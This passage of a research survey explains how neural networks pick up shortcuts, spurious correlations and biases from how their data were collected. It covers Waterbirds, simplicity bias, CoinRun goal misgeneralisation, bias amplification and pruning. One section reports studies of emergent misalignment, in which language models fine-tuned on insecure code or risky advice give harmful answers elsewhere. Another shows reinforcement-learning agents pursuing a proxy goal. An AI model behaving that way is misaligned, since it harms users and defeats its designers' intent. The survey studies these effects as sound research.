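This drop could have other causes, such as differences between the patients, so Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates themselves. They selected images so that pneumonia was either equally common at the two institutions or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference improved the network's score on new images from those institutions, but not on images from the third. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease and observed the effect.

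Zech and colleagues found that networks performed significantly worse at new hospitals than at the original ones in only three of five comparisons. A network may be able to tell from the marks on an image which hospital it came from, without relying on them enough to do worse at a new hospital.

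## When does a network learn the distortion instead of the intended pattern?

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for testing whether a network relies on a misleading trace. Each image shows a photographed bird pasted onto a background of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The bird is the *intended feature*, the property of the input that the designers want the network to base its predictions on. The link between background and label is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data but may not hold when the network is used.

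A network that identifies ducks by the water behind them has learned a shortcut, and it will probably mislabel a duck in a wood. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that shortcut learning is most deceptive when nobody notices it. Shortcuts are likely to go unnoticed on popular benchmarks, because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Predictivity and availability

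Networks often rely on the background even when the bird is the more reliable guide to the label, so reliability alone doesn't determine which feature they use. To explain why, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

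The researchers built artificial datasets in which they could vary each property independently. Every example began with two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the first matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the second matched it no more often than that. They then embedded both numbers in a longer input and multiplied the shortcut by a chosen factor to make it more available. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

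When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. They favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, provided it was available enough, and deeper networks relied on the shortcut more. Linear networks stayed much closer to the ideal, because thousands of overlapping examples leave only one best straight boundary, and rescaling an input does not move it. Rescaling did change the solution in the earlier model, which had two weights and one example.

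Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for two-layer ReLU networks. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and distance, where distance is how far the feature's class averages are from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a distance of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a distance of 1.04, so a shortcut with 85% accuracy outweighs an intended feature with 90% accuracy once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes very wide networks and uses several approximations. The difference between the features also appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result predicts the direction of the preference better than its size.

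In images, a feature can be more available because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. They then used the Waterbirds dataset, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted, by much more than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on the conflicting images. Networks trained to predict which celebrities people had labelled "attractive" similarly relied too heavily on smiles.

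### When networks ignore better evidence

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks' preference for simple features can be absolute. They called a feature simple if it needs few straight cuts to separate the classes. One of their datasets had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The first needed one cut. The other 49 needed four each, because the classes alternated in five bands.

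In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 more complex ones. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled feature values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 changed almost nothing. They then added noise to the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy. Networks still relied on it alone, although any of the others would have given 100%. The bias toward simple features therefore hurt accuracy even on new data from the same distribution.

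Networks trained on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, and a handwritten 1 to a picture of a truck, also used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem. However, the shuffling test measures only what a network's output depends on, and the network may have learned more than that.

Later work has looked at how the preference develops during training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on Waterbirds and regularly tested it on the bird alone and the background alone. Its response to the background settled much sooner. They proved that, early in the training of very wide networks, the spurious feature dominates if

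strength of spurious feature × (2α − 1) > strength of intended feature,

where α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If 95% of backgrounds match, the background needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If 60% match, it needs to be five times as strong. People's choices about which cases to collect affect α directly. The theorem covers only the start of training, so a network that meets the condition may still learn the bird later.

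Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate in practice than in a designed experiment. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a shortcut's correlation with the true label and found that the shortcut became more available as the correlation increased. A data collection habit that strengthens a correlation may therefore make the feature easier to learn as well as more predictive.

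The balance between availability and predictiveness depends on the architecture. *Sometimes less is more* used features based on parity, where the network has to learn which half of a string of bits determines the label. A longer string makes the feature less available, and wrong labels make it less predictive. Transformers performed better with wrong labels, while fully connected networks performed better with long strings. In one experiment, five short features were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally had trouble using the reliable feature once its string reached ten bits. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse. The two kinds also differed in size and training settings, so architecture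 may not explain the whole difference.

### Counting the bits

The number of examples can also determine which feature a network uses. Marty and colleagues explain this by treating learning as compression. If someone already has a set of pictures, you could send them the labels by sending a rule for predicting the labels and corrections to its predictions. The *description length* is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to state the labels given the rule.

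If a rule gives the correct label a probability p, stating that label takes −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014. Some of this cost is unavoidable because the labels are partly random, and it is the same for every rule. Leaving it out gives

total cost = bits for the rule + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of examples. A simple shortcut has a low fixed cost but a high cost per example. The intended rule costs more to state but less for each label. An ideal compressor picks whichever has the lower total, so its choice can change as N grows even if the mixture of examples stays the same.

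Suppose the background rule takes 200 bits to state and 0.25 excess bits per example. The bird rule takes 5,200 bits to state and 0.05 excess bits per example, because it ignores the background, which would help a little when the bird is blurred. The bird rule therefore takes 5,000 more bits to state but 0.20 fewer bits per example, so its total is smaller only when there are more than 5,000 ÷ 0.20 = 25,000 examples.

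Suppose people collected so few birds on unusual backgrounds that the background rule's excess falls to 0.06 bits per example. The bird rule then uses only 0.01 fewer bits per example, and the two rules' totals are equal at 500,000 examples. If the data contain no birds on unusual backgrounds, the background may predict the training labels at least as well as the bird does. In that case, the bird rule's total never falls below the background rule's.

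Counterexamples have this much influence because each one adds a lot of loss when a network relies on the shortcut. If the bird predicted the label perfectly, a network that used only a background matching the label in 95% of images would have an average loss about 0.29 bits per example higher than if it used the bird. At 99%, the difference would be 0.08 bits.

A third kind of rule can need the fewest total bits when N is very large. Training data often come from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, in which a feature has different links to the label. A complex rule can recognise the environment from small cues and then apply the link that holds there. If such a rule takes 50,200 bits plus 0.01 excess bits per example, it needs fewer total bits than the bird rule beyond 1,125,000 examples. The table lists the total bits for each rule.

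| Examples | Background rule | Background rule, few counterexamples | Bird rule | Rule using environment cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,700 | 800 | 5,700 | 50,300 |
| 25,000 | 6,450 | 1,700 | 6,450 | 50,450 |
| 100,000 | 25,200 | 6,200 | 10,200 | 51,200 |
| 500,000 | 125,200 | 30,200 | 30,200 | 55,200 |
| 2,000,000 | 500,200 | 120,200 | 105,200 | 70,200 |

A learner therefore favors the intended rule only when the amount of training data is between two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, it predicts the training environments better but may fail in a new one, where the cues are unfamiliar or relate differently to the label. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect against this.

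### Testing the account with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested both thresholds with pictures of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below five or not. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always determined the label, and its colour matched the label in 75% of images. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

In the second experiment, 15% of the labels were flipped, so shape could give at most 85% accuracy. Half of the images came from an environment where red meant a high digit and half from one where it meant a low digit, so colour alone was useless. But each image also had a watermark, a pattern in its last column of pixels, drawn from 50 specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, interpret the colour correctly and predict even the flipped labels.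 Networks relied mainly on shape at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermarks at larger ones.

To predict where these switches would happen, the researchers estimated how many bits each rule takes. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and gradually increased the number of examples. Before adding each new batch, they measured how many more bits it took to encode the batch's labels with the current network than with the fully trained one. They added up these extra bits to get the estimate for the rule. Across versions of the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the real networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point.

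In this method, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples, which makes simplicity similar to availability. The result shows that how easily a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when several are present, but not that networks are biased toward short descriptions in general. The experiments also used small fully connected networks and artificial features that were easy to separate, whereas real features often overlap.

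Real training may also fail to find the most economical rule. In *Sometimes less is more*, a transformer learning an 18-bit parity feature reached 75.7% accuracy on new cases after training on 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, it did no better than chance even on the training data. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, it reached 100%. More examples had made the correct rule worth learning, but the transformer needed more steps to learn it.

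### A coin at the end of the level

Similar ambiguities arise in *reinforcement learning*, where a program, called an agent, learns to choose actions that earn a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only if it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

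The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. The training levels had widely varied layouts, which taught the agents to handle new obstacles, but the coin was always at the end, so training did not separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

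Agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels were counterexamples, with the coin placed at random. Its positions may not even need to cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level could then find coins anywhere.

An agent's score may not show which goal it has learned, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of a level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking coins.

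Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. This fits the description-length account, although they did not measure the description length of either goal. A maze experiment gives further support, because agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random in a region around the corner during training made location a less reliable guide, but agents kept using it until the region was quite large.

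In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had been equally good guides to the reward in training, so the preference for colour came from the agent's inductive bias.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, such as "I am bored". This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*, and other researchers have produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

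A model fine-tuned on such a dataset could learn to give flawed answers only in the dataset's field, or to give them everywhere. Both rules fit the data, because it contains no good answers from other fields. The second rule may also be simpler, because it needs no condition for when to misbehave.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 by comparing the efficiency and stability of the general and narrow solutions, and found the general one much easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They searched for pairs of runs in which one fitted the advice better than the other yet also behaved better elsewhere.

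The largest advantage of this kind was between 10 and 19 points on a 100-point scale with only 24 questions, but between 1.5 and 4.1 points with 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. In general, the better a model fitted the risky advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere, which is consistent with a general solution being easier to reach. But the search covered one model and one dataset and changed only the training schedule, so it may have missed narrower solutions that other methods could find.

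Part of the effect may instead come from a loss of safety training, since fine-tuning can make a model lose what it learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on answers. The lowest-rated answers caused more misbehaviour, but the highest-rated ones also caused some. A loss of safety training can explain misbehaviour after training on good answers, which is hard to explain by a learned rule of giving flawed answers everywhere.

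In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the misbehaviour spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal representation of each of 822 prompts and its average representation of the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the response to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that gave the best result.

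The researchers also changed the form of the training examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour by 52.5% on average. The evaluation questions were ordinary conversation, so the result supports the idea that it matters how closely a prompt resembles the training examples. The result is harder to explain if the network learned a rule that applies regardless of the kind of prompt.

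Li and colleagues then compared the internal changes associated with misbehaviour in different models. Each change is a direction in the network's internal representation, and a similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same. In one family of models, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Fine-tuning on different data can therefore produce similar misbehaviour through different internal changes. Broad misbehaviour might still be easier for a model to learn than narrow misbehaviour, but not every dataset seems to lead to the same general solution.

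Superficial properties of the data can also distort these experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misbehaviour, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice brought the misbehaviour back, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

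The usual measure of misbehaviour is also fragile. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rate depends on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers and the chosen cut-off scores, and that it can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Such models may therefore have learned different rules.

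## Does a network copy a distortion or enlarge it?

A network that learns a distortion from its training data can reproduce it at the same strength, weaken it or strengthen it. *Bias amplification* occurs when the link between group and label is stronger in a model's outputs than in its training data. This can happen even when the model has learned the proportions in its data perfectly.

### Giving the likeliest answer

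Suppose a training set contains 100 pictures of people cooking, 70 of women and 30 of men. A model has to name the cook's gender in new pictures that give no other clue. If it always gives the likeliest answer, it answers "woman" 100% of the time. If it draws each answer at random using the learned probabilities, it answers "woman" about 70% of the time, which matches the data. The first rule is right 70% of the time and the second only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so anyone who picks models for accuracy will prefer the first rule, even though it amplifies the imbalance in the data.

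Most pictures give other clues to the cook's gender. Suppose 70 of 100 cooks are women, and gender is obvious in half the pictures of women and half the pictures of men. A model that labels those correctly and calls everyone else a woman will count 35 + 50 = 85 women. If gender is obvious in 90% of each group, it will count 63 + 10 = 73. Amplification from this source therefore shrinks as recognition improves.

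*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to measure the effect in models of this kind. Its model described a photograph by naming the activity and the people and objects involved. It scored combinations such as "cooking" and "woman" together, so one could serve as evidence for the other. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training set and 84% of the cooks in the model's descriptions of new images.

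The share of the more common gender rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 3.6 points across 66 types of object in a second task. Only about 46% of activities and 66% of objects showed any amplification. It was stronger where the training data were more lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people.

Zhao and colleagues then changed how the model chose its answers, without retraining it. They adjusted its scores so that, across the whole test set, the predicted share of men in each activity was within five percentage points of the training share. Average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing how a model chooses its answers can therefore remove much of the amplification, although this does not prove that all of it arose at that step.

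### A measure with a direction

A model can label too many cooks as women, or it can label too many women as cooking. The measure in *Men Also Like Shopping* does not separate these errors. Wang and Russakovsky introduced one that does in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021). To measure the effect of group on label, one calculates for each group a and label t

Δ = P(model predicts t | group a) − P(true label is t | group a).

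The measure averages these differences over all pairs of group and label, with the sign reversed for pairs that occur together no more often than chance. Suppose two groups are equal in size, 60% of one and 40% of the other have a positive label, and the model predicts 68% and 32%. Each of the four differences then contributes 0.08, so the amplification is 0.08. For the opposite direction, the matching formula in *DPA* (2024) compares P(predicted group | label) with P(group | label).

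An amplification of zero means the model copies the bias in the data, and a negative value means the model reduces it. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that this measure compares the model with the data, not with equality between groups. A model that exactly reproduces a very unequal dataset therefore has an amplification of zero.

### An artificial group

Real groups differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes amplification. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by creating artificial groups. They took standard image datasets, labeled a random half of the classes positive and the other half negative, and inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative. The inverted images formed one group and the remaining images formed the other.

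The researchers set the strength of the bias with a number ε between 0 and ½. They inverted a fraction ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones. At ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so someone who knew only whether an image was inverted could guess its class correctly 80% of the time.

At ε = 0 there was no bias and so no amplification. At intermediate values, the networks consistently amplified the bias, generally by more as ε increased, until the bias was close to its maximum. At ε = ½ the group determines the label completely, so the bias cannot be amplified further. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the networks dampened the bias at ε = ½, probably because they sometimes failed to recognise an inverted image.

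The rule of giving the likeliest answer helps explain why amplification grows with ε. Suppose the object in a picture favours the negative class by 3 to 1, but the picture is not inverted. At ε = 0.1, the lack of inversion favours the positive class by only 1.5 to 1 (0.6 to 0.4), so the object decides the answer. At ε = 0.3, it favours the positive class by 4 to 1 and outweighs the object. Hall and colleagues counted only each network's final answers, so their results do not separate the effect of this rule from that of what the network learned.

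### Capacity and ease of recognition

Hall and colleagues also varied the networks' capacity by changing their depth, their width and the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. In each case, amplification was lowest at medium capacity and higher on both sides. They suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easy to extract, which here is the inversion, while a large network can extract both the object and the inversion and use the inversion to make its predictions more confident.

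Tuning a network for accuracy does not necessarily minimize amplification. The most accurate networks used a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Accuracy also kept rising with depth and width across the whole range, even where amplification had begun to increase.

Amplification also varied during training. It was strongest early on, when the networks were already accurate on images whose inversion matched the usual pattern but very inaccurate on the rest. It declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end. This is consistent with simplicity bias, since inversion is easier to recognise than an object's class.

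To test that explanation, the researchers swapped the roles of the two features. The networks now had to classify images as inverted or not, and the object defined the group. Early in training, the networks dampened the bias instead of amplifying it.

A further experiment varied the difficulty continuously by blending two photographs in each image, one showing the class and the other the group. When the class photograph was more visible, the networks dampened the bias. Once the group photograph was more visible, amplification rose steadily and eventually became positive. Together, the two tests are good evidence that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class. However, the groups were artificial and the tasks had only two classes. *Position* also notes that generative models and the several training stages of language models may behave differently.

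### Scoring students' answers

Amplification also occurs with real groups. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained the language model BERT to score written answers from a Californian science test for eighth-grade students. Human raters gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. About 14% of the answers came from students still learning English, and few of those answers earned 2 points. The researchers used only 1% of the available training answers, to imitate the small datasets that most test questions have.

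On all five questions they studied, the model widened the gap between the two groups' rates of top scores. The increase was between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, which made the gap 3.4% to 9.0% larger than in the human scores. Wang and colleagues show that this increase always equals the sum of two differences:

(wrongly raised, other students − wrongly raised, English learners) + (wrongly lowered, English learners − wrongly lowered, other students).

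Each term is a share of all the answers in that group. Suppose 30% of other students' answers and 10% of English learners' answers deserve the top score. For the other students, the model wrongly gives the top score to 3% of answers and wrongly withholds it from 3%, so their rate of top scores stays at 30%. For the English learners, it wrongly gives the top score to 1% and withholds it from 3%, so their rate falls to 8%. The gap grows from 20 points to 22, even though the model makes mistakes on a smaller share of the English learners' answers.

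The researchers attribute the amplification to the shortage of top-scoring answers by English learners, which gives such answers very little influence on the loss. The evidence for this is mixed. Adding 20 real answers of this kind reduced average amplification by a third or more on three questions but made little difference on the other two, and results varied considerably between training runs. The researchers also treated the human scores as correct, so they could not detect unfairness in the raters' judgements.

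### Equal groups, unequal accuracy

Bias amplification, by definition, starts with a link between group and label. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, asked what happens when there is no such link and the groups are the same size. They compared two gaps in accuracy:

- d̃ is the gap when a separate model learns each group.
- d is the gap when one model learns both groups together.

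The amplification factor is k = d/d̃, where d̃ is the gap between two groups' scores when each group has its own model, and d is the gap when one model is trained on both. If the separate models score 95% on one group and 85% on the other, d̃ is 10 points. If the joint model scores 94% and 82%, d is 12 points and k is 1.2. A factor above one means joint training has widened the gap.

They built test cases from CIFAR-100 by combining an easy pair of classes with a hard one. In one case, the easy pair was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard pair was medium-sized mammals and carnivores. ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, eventually fitted the training images of both pairs perfectly, but the gap between the pairs on new images stayed wider than training on each pair separately would have produced.

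Across 30 such combinations, k was 1.19 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 for LeNet, an older and simpler network. The data were the same, so the difference came from the models. LeNet's lower k may only reflect poor performance on every group, because the simpler networks were inaccurate overall. Making ResNet-18 wider brought k down almost to one, and penalising outputs that change sharply with the input brought it below one. Stopping training early increased k.

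Bell and Sagun then tested real photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces that annotators have labelled by perceived race, gender and age. They equalised the number of images in each race group, matched the groups' age distributions and trained ResNet-18 to predict age. The model was generally less accurate on faces labelled Black than on other faces, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider after joint training than separate training predicted. For faces labelled white, the gaps were smaller than predicted.

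Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes. The model's accuracy gap between the poorest quarter of households and each other quarter was again wider after joint training. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers equalised the groups' sizes but could not match the kinds of object in them. The model also used features from a network already trained on ImageNet, and those features may have favoured richer homes from the start.

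Two sets of photographs can be equal in number but differ in other ways. If the photographs of one group were darker or blurrier, that group would be harder to learn because of how people took or collected the pictures. Comparing joint and separate training is still informative, because both use the same photographs.

### When image generators seem to amplify

A *diffusion model* creates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Because it produces random samples instead of the single most likely image, by the arithmetic of the cooking example it should roughly copy the proportions in its data. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, at first appears to exaggerate them. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the model's images of people in 62 occupations with its training images.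 It measured amplification as how much further the percentage of women was from 50% in the generated images than in the training images. For engineers, the percentage fell from 25% in the training images to 10% in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

But the comparison was misleading because the training captions differed from the prompts. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't specify gender, but about 60% of the captions did, and caption writers tended to mention it when it was unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the model's output.

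Seshadri and colleagues repeated the measurement with captions that were more like the prompts. They also tried using the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without explicit gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
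| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions specify which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, it was 2.05 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from a distribution shift between captions and prompts, which arose because people tend to mention what is surprising. People who type short prompts still get images that are more stereotyped than the training set as a whole, but the model is mostly copying what it learned from similar captions.

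### Settings chosen after training

The settings used to generate images matter as well. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied these settings while keeping the trained model fixed. One of them is *guidance*, which makes an image follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the program compares the model's prediction with the prompt to its prediction without it, and exaggerates the difference:

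guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

An idealised calculation shows why guidance can amplify a bias. Suppose that 90% of the images for a prompt should show women, which is odds of 9 to 1, but women and men are equally common without a prompt. If guidance sharpened the probabilities exactly, setting w to 1 would square those odds to 81 to 1, or almost 99% women. Real generators follow this calculation only approximately.

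The experiments used coloured digits and a set of faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. Stronger guidance made the generated images more biased. The same model's images were less biased than its training data with weak guidance and few steps, but more biased than that data with strong guidance.

The share of Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers that matched the stereotype also varied with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%. Adding steps soon stopped improving image quality but continued to increase the bias. Because the bias depends on the settings, a measurement of it is incomplete without them. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of male lawyers in the training data, so their result does not show whether the model amplified that share.

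### What pruning removes

*Pruning* sets many of a trained network's weights to zero so that it needs less memory and computation to run. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019), removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6%. For 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains. Storing the weights with less precision, another way to compress a network, affected far fewer classes.

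The images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were often unusual or ambiguous. People judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. The disputed images also showed several objects more often. So some of what a pruned network loses may be its ability to reproduce doubtful labels.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Pruning away 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which networks wrongly called men blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women. They conclude that pruning amplifies bias against underrepresented groups.

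The full results are less one-sided. The rate for men started very low and rose from about 0.9% to 1.4%. The share of blond people the networks missed also rose, from about 63% to 68% for men and from 19% to 27% for women. In relative terms, the total error rate grew by about 25% for both. Pruning redistributed the errors, but whether it widened the gap between men and women depends on which errors one counts. The evidence for a widening gap is stronger for age, since the total error rate grew by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

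### Is it a data problem?

Bell and Sagun describe a "frequent refrain" in machine learning that unequal performance is the fault of the data, not the algorithm. Some evidence supports this. Networks showed no bias amplification in the inverted-image experiment when the data were unbiased, and most of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification disappeared when the researchers compared similar cases. More data can also reduce unequal performance that imbalance did not cause. When Bell and Sagun added faces labelled Black to their balanced set, making that group about 1.6 times as large as the others, its accuracy gap with every other group narrowed.

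Critics of the refrain reply that people also choose how to design and train models. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021) argues that architectures, losses and training strategies can increase or reduce unfairness, and that a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to obtain because the data reflect real inequalities.

The experiments favour the opponents' narrow claim that data alone do not determine the size of a disparity. Researchers changed that size by altering the network's capacity, the way it chose its answers or the settings of an image generator, while keeping the training data the same. Later training on human preferences may change it again. But the data still matter. Suppose that half of all cooks are women, that 67% of the cooks in a collection of photographs are, and that a model raises the share to 84%. The collection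 then accounts for 17 percentage points of the error and the model for another 17, so removing the model's amplification would still leave the 17 points from the collection.

Balancing the data would not reliably fix the second part either. *Position* gives the example of a designer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate reported in official US employment statistics. Matching that rate in the training data is not enough, and no one yet knows how to calculate what rate the training data would need.

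## Why does more data from the same source often fail to help?

More data helps when a model makes mistakes because it has had too few examples. It often fails to help when the mistakes come from how cases enter the dataset, because a larger dataset collected in the same way has the same fault. In the chemistry experiment, for example, a smaller set of random reactions produced a better model than a larger set chosen by people.

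### Which cases enter the dataset

Suppose a case with input x and label y enters the dataset with probability s(x, y). The training distribution is then

P_train(x, y) = P(x, y) × s(x, y) ÷ f,

where P is the distribution in the world and f is the fraction of all cases that people record. If the label is 1 or 0, the odds of a 1 for a given input are

odds in the data = odds in the world × s(x, 1) ÷ s(x, 0).

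Suppose 20% of patients with a certain cough have pneumonia, whatever their age. A hospital builds an archive of their chest X-rays, keeping every older patient's X-ray but only a tenth of the younger patients'. Selection depends only on the input, so the ratio s(x, 1) ÷ s(x, 0) is one, and 20% of each age group in the archive have pneumonia. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) calls this kind of distribution shift *covariate shift*. A larger archive does help here, because a flexible model with enough data can learn the right rule for both age groups. The amount needed depends on the learner, since a network may rely on a shortcut until the dataset passes the crossover size, above which the intended rule needs fewer bits than the shortcut.

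Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have pneumonia, and the hospital keeps every X-ray that shows it but only a quarter of the others. The archive then receives 20 X-rays with pneumonia and 20 without, so the model learns that the risk is 50%. It will learn the same figure from a million patients. If X-rays that show pneumonia are four times as likely to be kept for everyone, the model still ranks patients correctly, and someone who knows the ratio can correct the model's odds by dividing them by four. If the ratio is four for men but one for women, the model will give a man a risk of 50% and a woman with the same true risk 20%.

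If a hospital never X-rays pregnant patients, their selection probability is zero, and its archive will contain none of them no matter how large it grows. For a model trained on this archive, inductive bias alone determines the predictions about pregnant patients.

The formula assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Suresh and Guttag contrast the smile detector, which improved with more photographs of women, with a hypothetical model trained on people's ratings of job candidates. The second model classifies women as suitable much less often than men, and adding ratings of more women does not change this. The ratings are a substitute for ability, and more of them only give the model a more precise estimate of the raters' opinions.

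### How far off a large sample can be

In 1936, the magazine *The Literary Digest* received 2.3 million completed questionnaires about the US presidential election and predicted a landslide for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. As Glauner and colleagues recount, the magazine had taken its addresses mainly from car registrations and telephone directories, where richer households were overrepresented. George Gallup predicted the result accurately from about 3,000 interviews.

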